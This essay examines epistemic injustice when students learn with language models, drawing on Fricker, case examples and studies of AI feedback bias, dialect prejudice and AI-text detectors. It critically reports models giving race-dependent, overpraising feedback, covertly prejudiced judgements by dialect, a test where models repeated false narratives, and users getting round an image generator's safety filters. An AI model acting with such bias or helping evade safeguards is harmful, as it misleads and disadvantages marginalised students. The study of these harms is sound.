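# Epistemic injustice in learning with AI: marginalised students' knowledge and the answers of language models

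## What epistemic injustice means and how language models enter learning

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower. A jury commits it when it disbelieves a truthful witness because of his race, and a society commits it when its vocabulary leaves some of its members unable to explain what has happened to them. The British philosopher Miranda Fricker named the idea, and most later work starts from her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. McGlynn, in a survey also titled *Epistemic Injustice*, takes "injustice" to mean treatment or outcomes that are harmful, unfair and undeserved, so being ignorant or losing an argument does not qualify on its own.

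Students now put questions to chatbots, which raises a new kind of case for the idea of epistemic injustice. Chatbots are built on language models, which generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on a very large body of earlier writing. Much of what people know is missing from that writing. This gap matters most to marginalised students, whose groups have less social power to shape what counts as knowledge. When such a student asks about her own community's history, land or sea, the answer may leave out what her community knows or get it wrong. Whether this wrongs her depends on what kind of wrong epistemic injustice is.

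### Two ways to wrong a knower

Testimonial injustice is giving a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about their identity. In her first chapter, *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) takes her main example from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a young Black man in Alabama in 1935, is on trial for raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer shows that whoever beat her led with the left fist, but Robinson's left arm was disabled by a machinery accident in boyhood. The all-white jury still convicts him. Under cross-examination, Robinson admits that he did odd jobs for Ewell without pay because he felt sorry for her. He then loses what little trust he had, because a Black man in that town is not allowed to pity a white woman. Fricker insists that the jurors sincerely find him guilty, rather than privately believing him and convicting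 him anyway. Prejudice distorts their judgement of who is telling the truth, so Robinson cannot pass on what he knows about that day.

Much undeserved doubt is not testimonial injustice, because it does not come from prejudice. Fricker imagines a philosopher who looks a man up online, finds his name under medical sciences, takes him for a doctor and discounts his opinions in a debate on ethics. He is in fact an ethicist who works in a medical department. The philosopher has misjudged him but done him no testimonial injustice, and Fricker thinks the same would be true if her search had been hopelessly careless. Some prejudices also affect more of a person's life than others. Referees at a science journal who dogmatically dislike one research method do an injustice to the researchers who use it, but that dislike does not affect those researchers in court or at the bank. Robinson faced racial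 prejudice everywhere. Fricker calls his kind of injustice systematic and treats it as the central case.

A hearer has a duty to match the credibility she gives a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth, so she can still trust experts more and disbelieve people who are wrong. Fricker holds that credibility excess, or more trust than a source deserves, is not normally a testimonial injustice, but later writers dispute this. In *Think Interview*, a 2023 conversation, Fricker and Law discuss an extreme form of testimonial injustice in which nobody asks the speaker at all, because prejudice has already ruled out people like her as sources on the topic.

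Hermeneutical (interpretive) injustice concerns intelligibility rather than trust. It occurs when a person cannot understand or convey her experience because others formed the shared stock of concepts without her group. Fricker set out the idea in *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation* (2006), a year before the book. Her standard example is Carmita Wood, who worked in Cornell University's nuclear physics department in the 1970s. As Falbo (2022) retells it in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, Wood quit after her boss made persistent sexual advances, and the form for unemployment insurance asked her why. The term "sexual harassment" was not yet in use. Wood wrote "personal reasons" and did not get the insurance.

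Fricker argues that the concept was missing because women had too small a part in the legal and political settings where people decided what counted as a good reason for leaving a job. If Wood's boss also lacked the concept, he lost nothing by it. Without that kind of exclusion, a missing concept is only bad luck. Before germ theory, for example, nobody could make proper sense of an infection, but nobody had wronged them. In the interview with Law, Fricker arranges the cases along a continuum. At one end, a person cannot make sense of her experience even to herself. At the other, she and her friends understand it perfectly well, but the employer or police officer she needs to convince does not share the concept.

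### Earlier writers and a complaint about credit

Neither idea was new in 2007. In a 1988 essay, Gayatri Spivak, a theorist of colonialism, asked whether the "subaltern" can speak, and answered no. She meant people at the bottom of a colonial order, among them the colonised, the lower castes, the working class and women, and above all those who belong to several of these groups. In *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) summarise her argument that elites construct an underclass and then presume to speak for it, so that even resistance has to pass through the oppressor.

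Spivak later took back her claim that the subaltern cannot speak, calling it "an inadvisable remark". In her *Critique of Postcolonial Reason*, she recalls looking into the life and death of Bhubaneswari, whom she knew of through family connections. A Bengali philosopher with training similar to Spivak's wondered why she cared about Bhubaneswari rather than her two sisters, who had led such full lives. Bhubaneswari's nieces attributed her death to illicit love. This failure of communication unnerved Spivak so much that she wrote that the subaltern cannot speak. Her more careful wording is that the subaltern woman "cannot be heard or read", which places the failure with the audience.

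In *The Social Construction of Black Feminist Thought* (1989), published eighteen years before Fricker's book, the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins wrote about knowledge that thrived out of the dominant group's sight. In her theory of knowledge, as Kay and colleagues describe it, Collins values the wisdom that Black women gain from lived experience and pass on through relationships and community, and she relies on critical dialogue to test what powerful people claim. She also wrote about "controlling images", such as the contented Black servant who loves her white employers' family more than her own. Falbo explains that such images make an unjust arrangement look natural and give people a standard for blaming any woman who departs from it.

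*White Feminist Gaslighting* (Berenstain, 2020) argues that Fricker ignored work of this kind by women of colour and so failed to treat them as knowers, which is the wrong her book describes. Part of the complaint is about priority, since the critic Hortense Spillers had already described something close to hermeneutical injustice in 1984, when she wrote of a "lexical gap" where an understanding of Black women's sexuality should be. Berenstain also objects to the history, because Black women had been analysing sexual coercion by employers long before activists met at Cornell. In oral histories that Berenstain quotes, Nancy White explains that white men harassed Black women because nobody could stop them, and that white women saw it and kept quiet because they lived off the same men.

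The most damaging evidence suggests that Wood understood what was going on. Fricker, relying on another writer's account, had written that Wood could not make adequate sense of her treatment even to herself. But in the transcripts of her hearing, Wood calls her boss a "dirty old man" who treated women as "second-class citizens and inferior beings". Before she left, she had also complained to his superior, who dismissed the complaint.

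Berenstain is right about this, and it moves Wood from one end of Fricker's continuum to the other. The concept still applies, because a woman who knows what happened to her but cannot get it onto a form is still harmed by a vocabulary that other people made. Fricker grants in the interview that oppressed groups may long have had concepts that others lack, and adds that the others "may like it that way". Later philosophers have called the refusal to use such concepts contributory injustice. Berenstain's wider charge, that Fricker's omissions help to uphold white supremacy, is harder to assess. She defines the fault by its function, whatever the author intended, and showing what a philosophy book does to a social order would take a different kind of evidence. Kay and colleagues acknowledge the limitations and still build on Fricker's framework, which seems sensible as long as one remembers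 that a concept missing from the dominant vocabulary may be in daily use elsewhere.

### Why schools are a special case

Unequal authority is part of the purpose of schools, which complicates judgments about epistemic injustice there. In *Education and Epistemic Injustice*, Kotzee starts from a bare definition of teaching, in which a teacher teaches a learner something. If the teacher has no command of the subject, the attempt will probably fail and may not count as teaching at all. So a teacher does not wrong her class by claiming to know more trigonometry than they do. Some educationists would like the relation to be more equal. Murris argues that prejudice makes adults miss knowledge that children offer, and that in the right circumstances the child can be the educator. Hand replies that teachers knowing more than their pupils is not a problem in itself. Kotzee accepts that teaching involves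 authority and asks how much of it teachers and learners each deserve. The answer presumably varies with the subject, since a teacher who is an authority on trigonometry may not be one on the local tides.

Few institutions confer credibility on the scale that schools do. A school ranks knowledge when it chooses a curriculum. It opens a tradition to students by teaching its books and discoveries, and closes off the traditions it omits, even to children who grew up in them. Schools also certify people as knowers. People judge expertise by credentials, and Kotzee thinks they are quite right to, but credentials carry forward any unfairness in admissions, and those admitted become the next generation's teachers and scholars. Because schools constantly compare students, as in examinations, overrating some students can harm the others even if nobody has a low opinion of them.

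Schools also train habits of belief. Kotzee says education has a double function: it supplies knowledge, and it shapes the character of a person who will judge claims for the rest of her life. She has to learn to avoid both gullibility and blanket scepticism. For the sake of that training, teachers sometimes depart from fair credit, praising weak work to keep a child going or criticising good work more harshly than it deserves. A child can also pick up habits that no teacher intended, such as assuming that what her grandmother told her does not belong in an answer.

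In a classroom, it is hard to say where ordinary ignorance ends and hermeneutical injustice begins, because all pupils lack concepts and it is the teacher's job to supply them. Kotzee sees a problem with the view that the merely uneducated suffer no injustice because the concepts exist and nobody is withholding them. Feminist scholarship also exists, yet many women go through school without encountering it. He also doubts that every experience deserves to be voiced, and points out that nobody expects a teacher to help a skinhead express his contempt for immigrants more eloquently.

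Another of Kotzee's examples is less convincing. An art student from a developing country paints only shallow, sentimental scenes of home, with farm animals, sunsets and national heroes, and her teacher tells her to broaden her range. Kotzee suggests that this may be education rather than injustice. He may be right, but the example assumes that her pictures are shallow, and the fairness of that kind of judgement is in dispute.

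### How a language model comes to give a default answer

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers run a vast amount of writing through it, much of it from the web, and adjust the billions of numbers inside the model so that the words that actually came next become slightly more probable each time. A claim that thousands of web pages repeat in similar words becomes a likely answer to a related question, but a claim that people only make aloud gives the model nothing to learn from. Kay and colleagues conclude that these models are more likely to reproduce the voices that are frequent and culturally dominant online, and to erase those of socially marginalised people. On subjects that many people have written about, frequent claims are often true, which is a large part of why the models are useful, but frequency is a poor substitute for truth where few people have written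 anything.

The developers then train the model further on human preferences. In a common version, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. If the raters like a clear, direct answer and cannot tell whether it is true of a particular bay, the language model learns to give clear, direct answers about bays whether or not they are true. The wording of the prompt also affects the answer. Each word shifts which continuations are likely, so a question that names a place, a people or a framework can bring out material that a more general question would not. A default answer is the one a model gives when the prompt names no culture, place or framework. Many chatbots can also search the web before they reply, which helps if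 somebody has written down the relevant knowledge.

### Local knowledge and a question about a fish

Local knowledge is what people know from living and working in a particular place or community, and it is often unwritten. A belief is not knowledge just because it is old or because the people who hold it have been treated badly. A village can hold a mistaken belief for a century, and so can a university. Local knowledge also varies from person to person and place to place. The people who set the nets and the people who sell the catch know different things, and what is true in one bay may be false in the next. Long contact with a place gives local people an advantage, because someone who has gutted fish from the same water every week for decades has seen things that a survey team on a short visit will miss.

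A way of knowing is a community's practices for gaining, justifying and passing on knowledge, such as observation across generations or oral teaching. Laboratory science has its own practices, which involve instruments, statistics and journals. Each set of practices has its typical errors. People who rely on memory recall unusual years better than ordinary ones, and researchers who publish an average may hide the one bay that differs from it. In an exchange reported by Kotzee, Siegel, a philosopher of education, holds that people with different perspectives can criticise one another only if they share some standards of evidence. Frank agrees, but asks why members of a dominant culture, who have good logical tools, so often fail to notice their own prejudices. Shared standards may therefore be necessary but not enough to ensure that people are heard.

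In an invented example, Teresa, a secondary-school student from a fishing community, has biology homework on a fish that her family catches. She asks a chatbot whether the fish spawns before or after March. It replies that the fish spawns after March, once the water has warmed. Her family has observed the opposite. The females they gut are full of ripe eggs before March and empty by the end of the month. The family dates the season by a wind that has a name in their own language, rather than by the month, and they say that the fish spawns when that wind sets in. The chatbot's answer includes months, water temperature and the fish's Latin name, but does not mention the wind.

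The disagreement about March is about a fact, and Teresa's family could be wrong. Eggs that look ripe may be weeks from release, boats go where the catch is good, and the chatbot may be repeating sound research. But that research may come from a colder coast, and the family may be right about its own. The missing wind is a different problem, because if the wind comes early one year and late the next, and the fish follow it, then "before or after March" has no fixed answer. If Teresa translated her family's knowledge into months to fit the question, she would lose the link to the wind that made it work.

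None of this is an injustice yet by Fricker's test. A false answer from thin data looks more like the philosopher's mistake about the ethicist than the jury's verdict on Robinson. An injustice would require something more, such as a history that explains why nobody with the power to publish ever asked fishing families what they had seen, or a teacher who marks Teresa wrong because the chatbot disagrees with her and her parents are only fishermen.

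## Testimonial injustice and whose word is believed

Suppose that Teresa's teacher is not prejudiced against fishing families. He compares her answer about the spawning season with the chatbot's, believes the chatbot and marks her wrong. She is right, and he gives her less credibility than she deserves. It is less obvious whether this is a testimonial injustice, and whether the chatbot has any part in it.

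### The argument, premise by premise

Kay and colleagues write that testimonial injustice between people involves a credibility deficit. When an algorithm is involved, it also requires a credibility excess, because people believe the account the technology spreads rather than the person or group it discredits.

1. A hearer who gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves, because of prejudice about her identity, does her a testimonial injustice.
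2. Teachers and students treat a language model's answers as the word of a source, and weigh them against what a student says.
3. They often trust the model more than its reliability on the question warrants.
4. When the model and the student disagree, this extra trust leaves the student with less credibility than she deserves.
5. Prejudice about her group helps to explain the loss, either because it shaped the writing that the model learned from or because it makes hearers quicker to side with the machine against someone like her.
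6. So a language model can be involved in a testimonial injustice.

"Involved" is weaker than "commits", because a forged letter can be involved in a fraud without committing it. Premise 1 is Fricker's definition, and premise 2 describes what people already do with chatbots. The other premises need defending, especially premise 5, because without it Teresa has only been unlucky.

### How far people trust a model

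*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on repeated conversations with an AI advisor, which give the best support for premise 3. Participants learned how far to trust the advisor only if the experimenters told them the correct answers. Without that feedback, an advisor whose answers had all been wrong so far persuaded them as much as one that had made no mistakes. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only in interactive conversations where the participant was already confident of the true answer. This protects Teresa somewhat, because she has seen the eggs, but not her teacher, who has never gutted a fish.

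Expertise in teaching only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and lay people recruited online made decisions about tutoring, some of them with AI suggestions. When the AI gave only a label and that label was wrong, the tutors were also wrong 66 per cent of the time and the lay participants 75.5 per cent. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions, though some of these questions were probably hard anyway.

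By contrast, *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT for quizzes, concludes that they did not over-rely on it. In 46 of 315 conversations, students ignored a correct suggestion and got the question wrong, while they followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer in only 13. But the paper also counts another 46 in which students got the question wrong after following advice that was correct but irrelevant. Including these, bad or useless advice misled students 59 times, more often than they went wrong by ignoring good advice. The study shows that students often disregard a chatbot, but it is weak evidence that they can tell when they should.

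Students may also rely on a source they do not much trust. Students who took part in think-aloud sessions and interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) rated teaching assistants and instructors well above AI, which they faulted for inventing facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. They often asked AI anyway because they were afraid a person would judge them. Strictly speaking, these students do not give AI a credibility excess, though they may still use its answers in their homework.

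Premise 3 is therefore true of some people, mainly when they know little about the subject and nobody corrects them. A teacher from outside the area marking an answer about a local fish meets both conditions.

### What trust in the machine costs the student

Fricker would resist premise 4. She argues that credibility, unlike wealth, is not generally in short supply, and that a hearer can believe two people at once. She describes a family doctor whose patients assume that he can answer specialist questions. Their excessive trust burdens him, but it does not insult him as a knower. She allows one exception, a boy from a ruling elite whom everyone flatters until he becomes closed-minded and unable to take criticism. She thinks the accumulated flattery wrongs him, though no single instance does. Neither example fits a chatbot, so if too much trust in a model wrongs anyone, it must wrong a third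 party.

Fricker's main example, the trial of Tom Robinson, shows how that can happen. She calls it a zero-sum contest between the word of a Black man and the word of a white girl, since the jurors could not believe both. Luzzi (2023) credits the philosopher José Medina with the general point that excess credibility for one social group can bring a deficit for another. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) further argues that Fricker's rule, that hearers should match credibility to evidence, cannot rule out a type of injustice the paper calls distributive.

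Credibility may not always work like this, but premise 4 holds when the situation forces a choice between answers, as marking does every day. A homework question with one correct answer puts Teresa in Robinson's position, because if "after March" is right, "before March" is wrong. If the teacher instead writes both answers on the board and asks the class how they could find out which is right, trusting the chatbot need not mean trusting Teresa less.

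Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, describes a real case from medicine. In July 2020, a US hospital discharged a woman named Kathryn while she was still in a precarious condition. An automated system had given her a high score for the risk of misusing opioids. She knew she had never misused drugs, but her word counted for little against the score, and pharmacies turned her away too. Pozzi attributes this to doctors treating the score as a marker of trustworthiness, a sign people use to decide whom to believe. Being a gentleman was such a marker in seventeenth-century England. Doctors may disbelieve a patient if they have good reason to, but this score rests on population-wide correlations with factors such as how many doctors people have consulted, and the company that owns the system will not reveal how it weighs them.

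Doctors disbelieved patients in pain long before they had software, and Pozzi cites research showing that Black patients often receive too little treatment because of false beliefs about how much pain they can bear. The score adds an apparently neutral authority that neither doctor nor patient can question. *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies* (Symons and Alvarado, 2022) discusses a prisoner in a similar position. According to Kay and colleagues' summary, he lost his chance of parole because of a wrong output from an algorithm that predicts reoffending, and he stayed in prison even after he had given his human supervisors evidence for his case. He lost his standing as someone whose evidence counts, as well as his liberty. Symons and Alvarado accept that many epistemic harms are not unjust, but they argue that the unjust ones are a distinct kind of wrong.

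### The objection that a model is no hearer

This may seem to put the blame in the wrong place. A testimonial injustice is something a prejudiced hearer does to a speaker, but a model does not listen in the ordinary sense and has no feelings about fishermen. *Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition* (Crawford, 2021) sharpens the objection, though its subject is people. It locates the wrong in a failure of recognition, in which the hearer does not acknowledge the speaker as having a say in the terms of their exchange. On this view, a model cannot wrong Teresa because it can neither give nor withhold recognition.

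Some philosophers argue that a language model does not testify. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) starts from Robert Brandom's theory that to assert something is to act. A speaker who makes a claim commits to defending it with reasons and behaving accordingly. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire does not really mean it, because he does not grasp that he ought to grab his favourite toy and run. Almost everyone agrees that machines cannot be held morally responsible for what they do. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that machines cannot take responsibility for what they say either, and that their outputs give nobody a reason to believe anything until a person accepts responsibility for them.

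If a language model cannot testify, the teacher who believes it over a student has made a worse mistake than he realises, because only the student is a witness. This can still be testimonial injustice, since a hearer can wrong a witness by preferring a source that is not one. A judge who ignored an honest woman and relied on a goat's entrails would do the woman an injustice, even though entrails cannot testify.

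Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, allows machines a slightly larger role. He identifies three assumptions behind the view that only people can testify: a testifier has intentions, others can assess her as a rational and responsible agent, and others can trust her rather than merely rely on her. He accepts that machines meet none of these requirements. But people do acquire beliefs from them, as he did when a conversation with ChatGPT changed his views on affirmative action. He proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions: the output states or implies a proposition, an AI generates it without another person being directly involved, and receiving it feels much like being told something by a human. The third condition helps to explain premise 2, because a chatbot's reply reaches the teacher in the form in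 which he usually receives other people's word.

People can also discount what an AI system outputs. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) compares testimonial injustice with the way people dismiss any output of an AI system about its own inner states simply because it is an AI system. Teresa's case does not depend on whether a machine could be the victim of such an injustice.

### Injustice without a prejudiced hearer

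The objection about prejudice is harder to answer. One reply is that the injustice may be structural. Fricker holds that social power can operate without anyone exercising it. Her example is a group whose members tend not to vote because they think people like them are not political. They have no say even though nobody keeps them from the polls. But this is a claim about power. Her definition of testimonial injustice still requires something ethically bad in a hearer's judgement, so a purely structural version departs from her account.

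Some philosophers have made that departure. Almagro Holgado, Navarro Laespada and de Pinedo García (2021), in *Is Testimonial Injustice Epistemic?*, treat knowledge partly as a status that a community grants, and argue that unjust norms for granting it can cause the harm whether or not any individual is biased. Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, distinguishes interpersonal injustices, between two knowers, from systemic ones, between two classes of knowers, and incidental injustices from structural ones. If one flatmate refuses to believe that the other has washed the dishes, because he never cleans up, the injustice is interpersonal and incidental. If an education authority used a chatbot to write the answer key for every school on Teresa's coast, and children from fishing families lost marks year after year, the injustice would be systemic and structural,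 even if no teacher thought badly of them.

The structural reply has a drawback, because if every pattern in who gets believed counts as testimonial injustice, the term no longer singles out what the jury did to Robinson. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) comes close to using the term this broadly when it applies it to models that systematically downrank, mistranslate or fail to recognise text in non-dominant languages. Mistranslation harms speakers of these languages, but whether it wrongs them as knowers depends on why the model had so little of their language to learn from. Prejudice is part of the explanation if a government once punished children for speaking the language at school, but it may not be if the language simply has four hundred speakers.

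The other reply is that people build and deploy these systems, so people can answer for them. Freiman borrows the idea of "many hands", that when many people contribute to an outcome, the person closest to it often did not make the decisions. He thinks we should trace trust in a chatbot to people and institutions, just as trusting a bridge means trusting those who built and maintain it. Sparrow and Flenady warn that taking this too far can hold people responsible for claims they never made. A teacher who adopts a chatbot's answer as his marking key has made the claim his own. A company that sells a homework helper as reliable on every subject has at least vouched for it. But it would be a stretch to blame the worker who once compared two answers about a bay and preferred the clearer one. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over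 Medical AI*, hold that epistemic injustice depends on unequal power, so a remedy has to address power in how people develop and use the technology.

Given these replies, the argument succeeds in a limited form. A model is involved in a testimonial injustice when someone with authority over a student gives its answer more weight than it warrants, and prejudice, past or present, helps to explain why the student was not believed. The model is not the wrongdoer. The teacher who simply believed the chatbot made a mistake, but he is part of an injustice only if such prejudice helped cause the chatbot's error.

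### Amplified and manipulative forms

Kay and colleagues describe two forms of testimonial injustice in generative AI. In amplified testimonial injustice, a model reproduces and magnifies socially biased views from its training data. In manipulative testimonial injustice, people deliberately steer a model into producing falsehoods that discredit a person or group. They also describe two hermeneutical forms, which concern missing frameworks of interpretation and unequal access to information.

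Kay and colleagues' example of amplification comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In January 2023, NewsGuard prompted GPT-3.5 with 100 false narratives, and the model repeated 80 of them. Two months later, GPT-4 repeated all 100. One narrative held that bereaved parents from the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, were paid actors. These results are nearly four years old. The example also does not fit the category of amplification very well. As Kay and colleagues acknowledge, NewsGuard's testers asked for the falsehoods, so the test shows at least as much about manipulation.

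As an example of manipulation, they cite users of the forum 4chan who shared instructions for getting round the safety filters of Microsoft's image generator to make racist pictures. Because such tools exist, people can also dismiss real evidence as fake. A candidate for the US Congress claimed that the video of George Floyd's murder was a deepfake, a realistic forgery made with AI.

The amplified form matters more in classrooms because it can occur without ill will, in the answer to an innocent question. Kay and colleagues open their discussion of epistemic injustice with Flint, Michigan, where residents complained of discoloured, foul-smelling tap water after the city decided in 2013 to switch its supply to the Flint River. Officials dismissed them until academic researchers found high levels of lead. If a student in Flint had asked a chatbot about her water in those early months, and the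 chatbot had been trained mainly on official statements, it would probably have answered that the water was safe. A teacher might well have trusted that answer over her description of the smell.

Deliberate manipulation does reach schools, for instance when pupils fabricate images of a classmate. A teacher who tells a student that a machine wrote her essay is making an everyday version of the candidate's claim about the Floyd video. Unlike a propagandist, the teacher usually believes the claim, but the student too has to persuade someone that her work is genuine.

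### When the model judges the student

In the cases so far, a person decides whom to believe. Feedback software can remove that person, because a model responds to the student's essay. US school districts are piloting such tools, including MagicSchool and Khanmigo. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) tested how the feedback changes when the model receives a description of the writer.

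The researchers took 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders, who are usually thirteen or fourteen. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like shape on Mars is a natural landform. The researchers asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Meta's Llama) to comment on each essay as a middle-school English teacher. They then repeated the exercise with one added sentence describing the student, for example as Black, white, unmotivated or having a learning disability. The essays stayed the same, so any consistent difference in the comments came from the added sentence.

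To find the differences, the researchers compared how often each word appeared in two sets of comments. A word's odds are the number of times it occurs divided by the number of all other words. The method takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two odds and divides it by its standard error, which gives a z-score:

z = log(odds in set A ÷ odds in set B) ÷ standard error

The division gives less weight to differences based on few occurrences. Suppose that "evidence" occurs 200 times in 10,000 words of comments on white students and 100 times in 10,000 words on Black students. The odds differ by a factor of two, and z is about 5.7. If the counts were 4 and 2, the factor would still be two, but z would be only about 0.8, which could easily be chance. Tan and colleagues also made the estimates for rare words more stable by pulling them towards each word's frequency in the two sets combined.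 They kept words that occurred at least 30 times and had a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. They then listed the top 20 words for each label from those that were significant for more than one model. The table gives a selection.

| Label added to the prompt | Compared with | More common in the comments | Less common in the comments |
|---|---|---|---|
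| Black | White | great, excellent, powerful, experience | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar |
| Hispanic | White | cultural, family, English, vocabulary | evidence, claim, reasoning, counterargument |
| Asian | White | culture, respect, mindful, academic | evidence, claim, vague, counterargument |
| Female | Male | love, wonderful, empathy, feel | claim, data, specific, explain |
| English language learner | No label | spelling, tense, apostrophe, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning, counterargument |
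| Learning disability | No label | great, let's, easier, shorter | reasoning, analysis, compelling, vague |

Students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got more praise and less substantive criticism. Psychologists had already found that human teachers overpraise minority students and hold back criticism for fear of seeming racist. Comments to students labelled "English language learner" focused on spelling and grammar and covered the argument less.

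The models also responded to personal experience differently depending on the student's labelled race. Comments for students labelled Black called their personal stories powerful and invited more of them, while comments for students labelled white more often discouraged the first person and asked for facts from the article. Inviting students to write from experience is welcome when the experience bears on the question, but if the grade depends on evidence, students who weren't asked for it are at a disadvantage.

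Tan and colleagues also measured the share of the feedback's words that came from each list. Adding "Black" raised the corresponding list's share from 1.0 to 2.9 per cent, and adding "English language learner" raised its list's share from 4.9 to 8.7 per cent. Some rise was inevitable because the researchers had built the lists from words that distinguished those same comments, so only the size of the rise is informative. Adding "white" also raised the share of words from the list for Black students, by about a third, so any mention of race seems to bring out some language about identity.

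Whether this is testimonial injustice depends on how strictly one applies Fricker's definition. An essay about Mars is not testimony in the way that Robinson's evidence was, but judging someone's credibility includes judging her competence, and these comments treat some writers as less able to take a challenge. Knowing that a student is an English learner may help a teacher, and Tan and colleagues accept that adapting feedback to a student is not wrong in itself. Race is different, because the model has the whole essay and the writer's race is no further evidence of its quality. A human teacher who wrote these comments would commit testimonial injustice as Fricker defines it. When software writes them, responsibility falls on the company or school that supplied the label without checking how the tool used it.

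Two ideas from philosophy explain why kind feedback can harm a knower. Almagro Holgado and colleagues argue that people need "epistemic friction", the resistance others offer to their claims, to be knowers at all. A student who is told that her weak argument is powerful has lost some of that friction. *Self-fulfilling testimonial injustice* describes credibility deficits that become true because they help create the conditions that make them true. If a tool spares a girl hard questions about evidence for three years, she may become worse at handling it, and the low expectation will look accurate. Nobody has shown that this happens with AI feedback. Tan and colleagues measured the words used in feedback, and no student read the comments or revised an essay in response.

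Their study has other limits. Developers have since replaced all four models several times, and newer ones may behave differently. Tan and colleagues doubt that progress alone will solve the problem, and cite research in which models designed to be unbiased still made biased associations. Platforms also may not tell a model a student's race outright. When the researchers gave only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, some of the same language appeared, but the effects were smaller, less consistent and often noisy.

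The racial and gender findings also depend on the assignment. Only 24 to 38 per cent of the top words for identity labels overlapped between the two writing tasks, compared with 63 to 72 per cent for labels about learning needs and motivation. This measure counts only exact matches, and many of the words that did not match were near-synonyms. Even so, the study gives better evidence that a racial label changes the feedback than that the change is always the same.

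### Dialect and accusations of cheating

A student's dialect can have a similar effect to a label. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues gave language models, including GPT-4, texts in African American English and in standard American English, and asked about the people who wrote them. The models linked the African American English texts to more negative traits and less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical murder trials they sentenced the writers of those texts to death more often. The newer models gave much more favourable answers when asked directly about Black people, because training on human preferences had reduced their open prejudice but not their covert prejudice.

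In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), Bui and colleagues compared sentences in seven regional dialects with standard German. Every model they tested was biased against the dialect speakers. Unlike in the earlier study, naming someone as a dialect speaker produced more bias than the dialect itself. Neither study had models mark schoolwork, so how much a pupil's dialect lowers her essay grade remains to be measured.

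Software meant to detect AI-written text can also be biased against students who write in a second language. Liang and colleagues, in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61 per cent as AI-written, but they were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to choose common words. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the test essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

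That figure describes the detectors of early 2023 and should not be quoted for current ones. In *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment* (2024), Jiang and colleagues built their own detectors for essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers. The bias is therefore avoidable, at least when developers train a detector on the kind of essay it will judge, but a school that buys a general product has no such assurance about its own students.

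Even an unbiased detector can accuse innocent students. If a machine wrote 50 of 1,000 essays, a detector that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would accuse 45 students correctly and 9 or 10 falsely, so about one in six accused students would be innocent. All the innocent students and many of the guilty ones would say they wrote their essays themselves.

When a misconduct panel decides whether to believe a student, testimonial injustice can arise in Fricker's original sense, with human hearers. *Liberating students from epistemic injustice in academic misconduct processes*, an opinion piece by Courtenay, cites research suggesting that international students, mature students, Black students and students from poorer backgrounds are the most likely to be accused of misconduct. Courtenay worries that panels may hold an accent, slang or grammatical errors against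 a student. However, a higher rate of accusation does not show how many accusations are false, and a panel is entitled to doubt a denial because a guilty student can easily make one too.

A panel risks treating a detector's score as a marker of the student's trustworthiness, as Kathryn's doctors did with her opioid score. The detector's score measures how closely a text resembles other texts. The panel can get better evidence about this student by reading her drafts and asking her to explain her argument. If it does that for students who speak like its own members but relies on the score for the others, it commits a testimonial injustice against the others, however accurate the detector is.

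## Hermeneutical injustice and the concepts missing from an answer

A teacher can believe a student and still be unable to use what she tells him. Suppose Teresa's teacher trusts her family completely, but his answer key offers only "before March" and "after March", with no place for the wind they use to date the spawning. He and the chatbot work without the concept her answer depends on. This is not a testimonial injustice, because he does not doubt her.

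Writers on AI apply the term "hermeneutical injustice" to at least four situations. In the first, nobody has the relevant concept. In the second, a community has it but outsiders refuse to use it. In the third, a model misrepresents the community, and in the fourth, it works badly in the community's language. It helps to distinguish these situations because a new word would solve the problem in one but not in another.

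### Who has the concept and who lacks it

If the catch on Teresa's coast began to fail in a way that nobody could yet describe, she could not explain it to her teacher or even to herself. This would be a hermeneutical injustice, rather than bad luck, only if the description was missing partly because people like her family had been excluded, for instance because nobody who studied the fishery had ever worked with them.

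In the original example, Teresa's family does have a concept, and several philosophers have objected that Fricker's theory does not allow for people like them. Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, explains the dispute using overlapping circles, each containing one group's concepts. José Medina took Fricker's "collective hermeneutical resource" to be the union of the circles, or every concept that any group has. On that reading, the family's concept of the wind is already in the collective resource, so there is no gap. Mason (2011), in *Two kinds of unknowing*, and Dotson, in *A Cautionary Tale*, took Fricker to recognise only one circle, on which everybody depends. On that reading, the family could not have a concept of its own.

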